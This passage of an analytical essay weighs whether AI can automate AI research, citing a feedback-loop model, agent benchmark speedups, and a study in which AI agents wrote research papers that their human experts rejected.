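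Even a gain of this size matters. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised an earlier Anthropic report from February 2026 for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

### Does the feedback sustain itself?

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues show that it might not, because each discovery can make the next one harder to find. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers, chips or other outside inputs. With capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

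(return to research) × (growth in research effort per index point) × (index points from better algorithms) > 1

Research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year, so the first number is estimated at about 1. The third is about 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the product of the three numbers to exceed 1, the second must be above 1/6.5, which means that a new model scoring one point higher than the last must increase research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

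Nobody has directly measured how much productivity rises with each point a model scores. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. The newer model scores 16 points higher. If its users are four times as productive, the gain per point is 4^(1/16) − 1, or 9 per cent.

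The product of the three numbers is then about 0.6. In simplified terms, an advance in AI leads to a second advance 0.6 times as large, then a third 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the first. The feedback multiplies what people achieve, but it would die away without them. The true product may be lower, because the estimate uses the fourfold figure, which Anthropic itself considers too high. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4 per cent per point.

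But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, it would be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also describe temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing power. If AI cuts the computing power needed for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5 and then hardly changes until AI can improve the other process as well. Some methods are also close to a natural limit. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

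A slowdown would therefore not prove that AI lacks some general ability, because a shortage of chips or good data would slow even a perfect AI researcher. To tell the two explanations apart, we need to look at how AI systems fail when they have enough resources.

### Research with and without a score

AI agents do best when a computer can score their results. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster. The test leaves a lot of room for speedups, so the 52-fold gain does not mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

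Agents have also succeeded at a more open problem, using a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method worked less well on full-sized models.

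Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens without such a score. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from a model's training data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model and extra computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

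The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. asked for predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with ideas similar to the human authors', then tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, found that none worked, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. A reviewer called this "proof by example". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

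A second system, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated most of these mistakes on the question about changed data. It found a real dataset that had changed naturally, which was an improvement, but it ran out of money in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway AI improvement is imminent. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company restricts its use for advanced AI research. Their results are still good evidence that the models of mid-2026 could do the engineering for a research project but not direct one.

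### Is judgement a separate task?

Anthropic says people still have an advantage in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. If these are ordinary tasks, developers can automate them like any others, and Drexler's account still holds. If they all depend on one general ability, research may stall until a machine has it.

The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had something like the independent critics that Drexler recommends: a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and three outside reviewing tools. In fifteen rounds, the separate reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. This suggests that finding faults can be a separate service. But the evidence is limited because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

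The agents made poor use of the criticism, adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed better data or a new approach. The AI reviews mixed fatal objections with minor ones, and the agents gave them about equal weight. A critic can list faults without much knowledge of the project's history, but deciding which faults should end the project is harder to separate from the rest of the work, because it depends on what else the researchers could try and how much time they have left.

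Anthropic tested a smaller kind of judgement, choosing the next step in a research session. It took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a wrong choice, showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's answer as better 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

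At these moments, the researcher had chosen poorly. At 127 others, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would win about 42 per cent overall, so it was probably still behind Anthropic's researchers. But the quick improvement is what we would expect if judgement were a skill like any other.

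Anthropic thinks AI systems might be automating AI research before any of them has human-like general intelligence. It points out that AI systems have learned to do things they once failed at, such as explaining jokes, and that most AI progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which seldom requires brilliant choices. But it accepts that more computing power and data might not give AI the judgement of a great researcher, and that this might require a new kind of design. The argument about how most progress is made is also weaker than it looks, because a year of successful fixes may depend on one good decision about what to build.

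"Judgement" probably covers several abilities. Both of the agents' papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, even though the agents had read the rule. Better software for keeping track of instructions might prevent this. Recognising that a whole approach has failed, and thinking of a different one, is more likely to be a general ability. Researchers could test this by training a program on past research decisions about image recognition and asking it to choose projects on language models. If it chose well only in the field it had trained on, judgement would seem to be a set of separate skills that developers could build one by one. If only very broad models chose well in any field, the view that judgement depends on general ability would be much stronger.

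### What this means for the necessity claim

AI systems are already automating a large part of AI research, and none of them has a human ability profile. A person who could make a program 52 times faster would not normally forget a paper's page limit. This counts against the profile reading but does not yet refute it, because the systems surpass people at only parts of the research. The figures provide almost no evidence for or against the mechanism reading, because they measure results and not how the systems reach them.

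About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. These agents do not count against the single-system reading, because they are presumably instances of Claude, a broad model, and not separate specialists.

The collection reading requires only that the set of systems be broad as a whole, so a set that surpassed every human team at AI research but was useless for anything else would refute it. No such set exists, and the companies' own sets of systems are broad because their models are broad.

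Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so AI could rapidly become better at AI research while improving slowly at nursing or management. They think this progress would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, so AI's abilities would still have some breadth. Such AI might also discover methods that let AI learn almost anything efficiently. Wide breadth would then result from superhuman AI research, whereas the claim that human-like general intelligence is necessary requires that breadth to come first.

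The collection reading is probably false if the collection must cover most of what people do, because AI research, like drug design, seems to need only part of that. A weaker version, which requires only breadth across the field itself, is probably true of open-ended research. Choosing a project may draw on knowledge of algorithms, chips, data and what users need, and the agents failed at choices of this kind. Developers may still give their systems much more breadth than the research needs, because training on a vast range of human writing is the best way they have found so far to produce an AI that can do research.
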